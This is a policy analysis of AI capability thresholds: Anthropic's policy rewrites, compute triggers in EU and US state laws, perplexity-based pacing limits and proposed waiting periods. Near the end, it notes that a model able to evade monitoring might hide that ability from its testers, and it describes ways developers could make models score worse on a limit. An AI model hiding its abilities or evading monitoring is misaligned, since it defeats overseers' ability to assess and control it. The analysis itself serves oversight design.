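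In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research automation threshold because it could not fully automate entry-level research. Anthropic added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain what risks its models posed by pursuing goals of their own, and how it had reduced them. Three months earlier it had promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold. Anthropic therefore did much of what the threshold would have required without settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

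The assessments were subjective partly because the tests had become too easy. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a critic who noted that a Claude model had nearly reached the maximum score on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. The model's system card reported that heavy users thought it had multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. The critic saw very little evidence in the card against an imminent acceleration. wunan doubted the productivity figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

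Staff surveys are a poor substitute for tests. METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. The employee survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and METR thought the questions were also poorly framed. Anthropic had also paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it, which is what METR found in the autumn. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other evidence that could reveal acceleration earlier.

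The choice of question can decide whether a survey shows a doubling. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI had made respondents three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times when they were asked about the value of their work, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value if, for instance, AI mostly helps with work that wasn't worth doing before. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain from internal models, which is close to the tenfold gain her model implies. Both figures are rough, so their agreement is weak support for either.

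### Rewording a threshold

A company that writes its own threshold, judges whether it has met it and can change the wording at any time may move the threshold whenever it gets close. Anthropic's record gives this concern some support. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level research threshold. Reaching that level is not enough to meet the current threshold, which requires either that a model be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff or that progress double. The clarification in April excluded the interpretation under which AI would have met the threshold sooner.

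The consequences of passing a threshold have also changed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, normally allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause development where the policy did not require it, but this clarification did not commit it to pausing.

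The case for changing the early thresholds is that they were badly specified, and that following such rules to the letter would have produced more paperwork and worse tests. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, gives several examples. Staff finished one set of tests three days late, but the policy's definition of the testing interval was ambiguous. They replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. The policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model had scaled up sixfold, but nobody knew how to predict abilities that precisely.

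Some of those corrections also lightened Anthropic's obligations. For example, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work, but six months is a long time given how fast models are improving. A change can both fix a real fault and benefit the company, so the company's motives are hard to infer from the wording alone.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives a mixed assessment of the February rewrite. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. It also values the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

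The events of November count against the simplest version of the criticism. Anthropic could have waited for conclusive data or changed the wording again, but it declared the threshold met based on its expectations. That was easier because the declaration did not require it to stop anything. A harder test would be a threshold with an expensive consequence, such as delaying a profitable model.

Companies can correct their thresholds without being free to escape them. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its recent smaller revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but its version list has none for the February 2026 rewrite. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It could extend that power to revisions of the thresholds. For a year after any change, it could also report whether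 its models would have met the old wording as well as the new one. If a model met only the old wording, the company would have to explain publicly why the safeguards were no longer necessary.

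## Laws, agreements and proposed limits

The European Union, California and New York all use the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than the term AGI, to decide when their rules for advanced AI apply. Lawmakers have good reason to avoid terms whose meaning is still disputed, because a legislature may need a year to amend a statute, while a company can reword its own threshold at any time.

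### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The model's provider must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across society, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

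California's law, SB 53, has a higher threshold. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Those with annual revenues above $500 million are "large frontier developers". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report.

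New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as cheaper models trained to imitate one of those. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amended version follows California in using thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

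A revenue test spares universities and small start-ups the heaviest duties, and accountants already know how to check it. California also counts affiliates' revenue, according to the California Department of Technology, so a company can't avoid those duties by moving its models into a subsidiary. But the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose annual revenue rose from $200 million in 2025 to $800 million in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. A lab that was funded by investors and had no revenue would never count as large, however capable its models were.

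The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell in advance whether it will cross it. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

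operations, which is slightly above the European threshold and far below the American ones. The developer can also work from its hardware. If it has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it will pass 10^25 after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 290.

A threshold based on computing power can give earlier warning than a benchmark, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. California's definition makes use of this by covering developers who intend to use enough computing power, as well as those who already have. Outsiders can make rough estimates of computing power from chip purchases and electricity use.

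### What compute thresholds miss

California adds the computing power used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Without that rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by ending the original run just short of 10^26 operations and classifying the remaining training as something else.

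The total for training computation leaves out computation at the time of use. With the same training, a reasoning model may solve a problem in an hour that it couldn't solve in a minute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI also points out that the same amount of computation can produce different amounts of ability depending on the kind of training, with training for reasoning the clearest example.

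Efficiency gains gradually let capable models fall below a fixed computation threshold. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it. At the same time, cheaper chips will bring more developers over the threshold, which Orrick calls "scope creep". A fixed threshold can thus cover more routine models while missing more of the efficient ones.

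This may already be happening. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that the claim concerns most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that the strongest, such as Mythos, could have used more. If one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law. But many of its leading models would not legally be frontier models, and the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models. The European threshold would still cover any model above 10^25 operations.

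backslashN was more worried about international agreements. Some proposals assume that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If less computation is enough, there are many more clusters to watch.

A threshold for models also requires a decision about where a model ends. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent boundary between a model and the system built around it. The boundary can affect legal responsibility. The EU places different duties on providers of models and providers of systems. In one Chinese case, a court held the developer of a chatbot app, rather than the developer of the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because other parts of the app had elicited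 it. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. This definition is clear enough for counting computation, but it excludes a harness from the model even when the harness supplies much of the system's ability.

### Updating the number

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but California's stays at 10^26 until the legislature amends it. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

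*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.law) requires the department to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These requirements are sensible, but they favour compute over measures that track danger more closely. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is complicated, comes after training and is hard for outsiders to repeat. The department must also keep the definitions in line with technological developments, and it may find that no single measure meets all these requirements.

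For now, a crude trigger is tolerable because SB 53's duties are light. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. A false trigger means some paperwork for a developer. If California used the same threshold to forbid a release, errors would be far more serious. The state may soon need a better trigger, because in November it published next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

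SB 53 also sets a threshold for harm, defining catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, called the outcome a mistake. A hack that killed nobody and did $20 million in damage would reach only a fiftieth of the financial threshold, but it may be the best warning of a worse hack.

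### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. The main definition in federal law, from 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This includes software that recommends films, so the order's new name applies to that software too.

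The order could have resolved a carelessly written forecasting question overnight. Suppose the question was whether the US government would announce, by the end of 2026, that an American company had developed superintelligence. Such an announcement would have been a historic event on 28 September, but two days later a press release about a new customer-service chatbot might have met the condition. RAND's question about government declarations avoided this problem by excluding the word "superintelligence".

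The name could also mislead people about what an agreement covers. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Sam Altman, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said it committed labs to establishing safety standards and best practices for their systems. Someone who knew only the accord's title might think that it did not yet apply to anything. A contract or law that uses the word should therefore define it rather than rely on the government's or the industry's usage.

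The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks, and could modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all three features.

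This definition is not resolvable, partly because it gives no numbers for "long" or "most". It also requires only that AI match people, which is closer to what other writers mean by AGI. The self-modification condition is met if something could potentially happen that might plausibly have a certain effect, and an agent that can rewrite its own instructions arguably meets it already. Who has to comply with the bill depends on training compute, not this definition. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme if they trained a system with more than 10^26 operations, and the definition would mostly guide what the testers looked for.

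The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and conclusive evidence would come too late. So the treaty would also forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Inspectors would only have to enforce this limit, and the definition of superintelligence explains why it exists.

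### Perplexity as a limit

By late 2026, AI companies were discussing how to "pace" development, but Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A week earlier, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) had suggested what to measure.

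Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the average loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, so the loss is $-\tfrac14 \ln 0.04 \approx 0.80$ and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

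OpenAI measures this on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. These figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be.

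He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not pass it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The agreement would therefore need to define both when developers must stop and when they may continue. If the milestone is vague, even a strict limit would become hard to enforce once a developer wanted to pass it.

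Perplexity has a clear advantage over computation because it improves when training becomes more efficient. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who preferred it for this reason, since efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. Developers can also forecast the loss of a planned training run quite well, so they should usually know beforehand whether a model is likely to cross the limit.

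The limit might have to take effect soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's published models that falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one. The recent rate is based on only a few models, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the change could be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

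It is much less clear what the number means. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but perplexity does not compare AI with people. An excellent programmer would be bad at assigning exact probabilities to the next piece of a line of code, so testing people would not show which loss corresponds to human ability. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes the gap between perplexity and practical evaluations and the unknown lower limit of the loss.

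The measure also misses later training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. If in 2023 developers had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's loss, it would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including the move to reasoning models.

### Who would measure it, and how they could cheat

Each lab would score itself under the current proposal. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. Even if labs reported their scores honestly, the scores would not be comparable, because each lab tests on different code and splits text into tokens differently.

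Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 84. If one splits the passage into 105 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.70, and the second would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Labs could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

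A common test would be better still, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create one. Ivanov studied how much open models improve at a fixed perplexity and found that the result hardly depended on whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. The choice of text may therefore matter less than feared, at least for honest developers.

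Developers who wanted to cheat on a limit based on test scores would want a model to look worse than it is, which is the opposite of their incentive with benchmarks. Training on the test questions would only bring the model closer to the limit.

Making a model look worse is easy. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but any text with a Z in it would have probability zero, and the model's perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that at once. A subtler method would be to pick tokens that make up 1% of the test and train the model to give them a probability of one in a million, where it would otherwise have given one half. This adds

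$$0.01 \times \ln(500{,}000) \approx 0.13$$

to the loss, so a model that should score 0.68 scores 0.81.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its predictions improve. But auditors might disagree about what counts as cheating. A company could have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, and either kind of training could raise the model's loss on the standard test.

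The other weakness they emphasize is that research would continue while the limit held. If researchers kept finding improvements worth 0.156 a year, a company that had waited six months could lower its loss by almost 0.08 soon after the limit ended, which would undo much of the delay. The unused methods could also spread through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into better training methods as well, though this would be harder to verify than a score. They still think a simple perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since it would slow progress for a while and people could improve the standard later.

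### Kaplan's figures

On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. He warned that people should compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, because the companies had measured loss on different code. He also compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the numbers:

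| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The same effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

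The examples make a convincing case against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already acknowledged that it misses progress outside pretraining, and his proposal refers to "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's more worrying objection is that a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity limit could leave the fastest route to such a system open and make that route more dangerous.

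Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure. A company could understate a model's ability by giving it too little time or too few tools in a test. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also be good at hiding that ability from its testers. Even a developer with full access to its data can take months to decide whether research has doubled in speed, as Anthropic's experience shows. Kaplan envisages evaluators working inside labs, who would at least see more than a published score.

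### Waiting before a model builds its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside testers and evaluators inside labs would examine models, and the government could block risky training.

The company and the regulator would need to agree on when to start counting days. Developers often train a model in stages and use early versions internally, so "the end of training" could mean any of several dates. The company and the regulator would also need to agree on what it means for a model to help build another. Writing training code clearly counts, but generating practice problems, reviewing an engineer's plan or answering a researcher's question might not.

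"Much stronger" is the easiest part to exploit. Suppose the law defined it as scoring ten points higher on Anthropic's index than the company's previous model. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three points higher than 3.5, and 3.7 scored seven points higher than 3.6. Neither step would have required a wait, although together they total ten points. A company could avoid the rule indefinitely by training models in small steps. To prevent this, the law could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

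A wait of that length would allow time for one serious investigation. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 78 days and covered one question at one company. If the evaluators found a problem on day 80, they would need the power to extend the wait, because otherwise the company could still use the model ten days later.

### Microsoft's graduated limits

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a larger role for governments. "Frontier-defining" models would have to undergo government testing before release. Governments would also set "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, with safeguards and limits that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase. They would have legal authority in advance to respond to other dangerous abilities, first by demanding information and tests and, if necessary, by restricting access to computing power.

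The paper's summary gives no number for any of these steps. That leaves regulators free to respond to dangers nobody predicted, but developers could not tell in advance which limits would apply to their next model. Whether a model defines the frontier also depends on what other companies have built, and some of their best models may be secret. A test before release would not cover models kept for internal use, so the limits on autonomous research would have to cover them.

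Those limits are meant to prevent AI from building successive generations of AI "without meaningful human oversight". A company could technically comply with such a rule by having someone approve every experiment. If its agents propose 1,000 experiments a day, one person working eight hours has about 29 seconds to review each. A regulator could ask for records of how long reviewers spend and how often they refuse, though a company could raise the number of refusals by having reviewers reject a few harmless experiments.

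Microsoft also wants computing providers to identify customers who obtain enough computing power to train a frontier model. Regulators could use the providers' records to check what developers report about their training runs. The providers, including Microsoft, would have a financial interest in the result because they sell computing to the developers. Regulators would need a different way to check a developer that has its own data centres.
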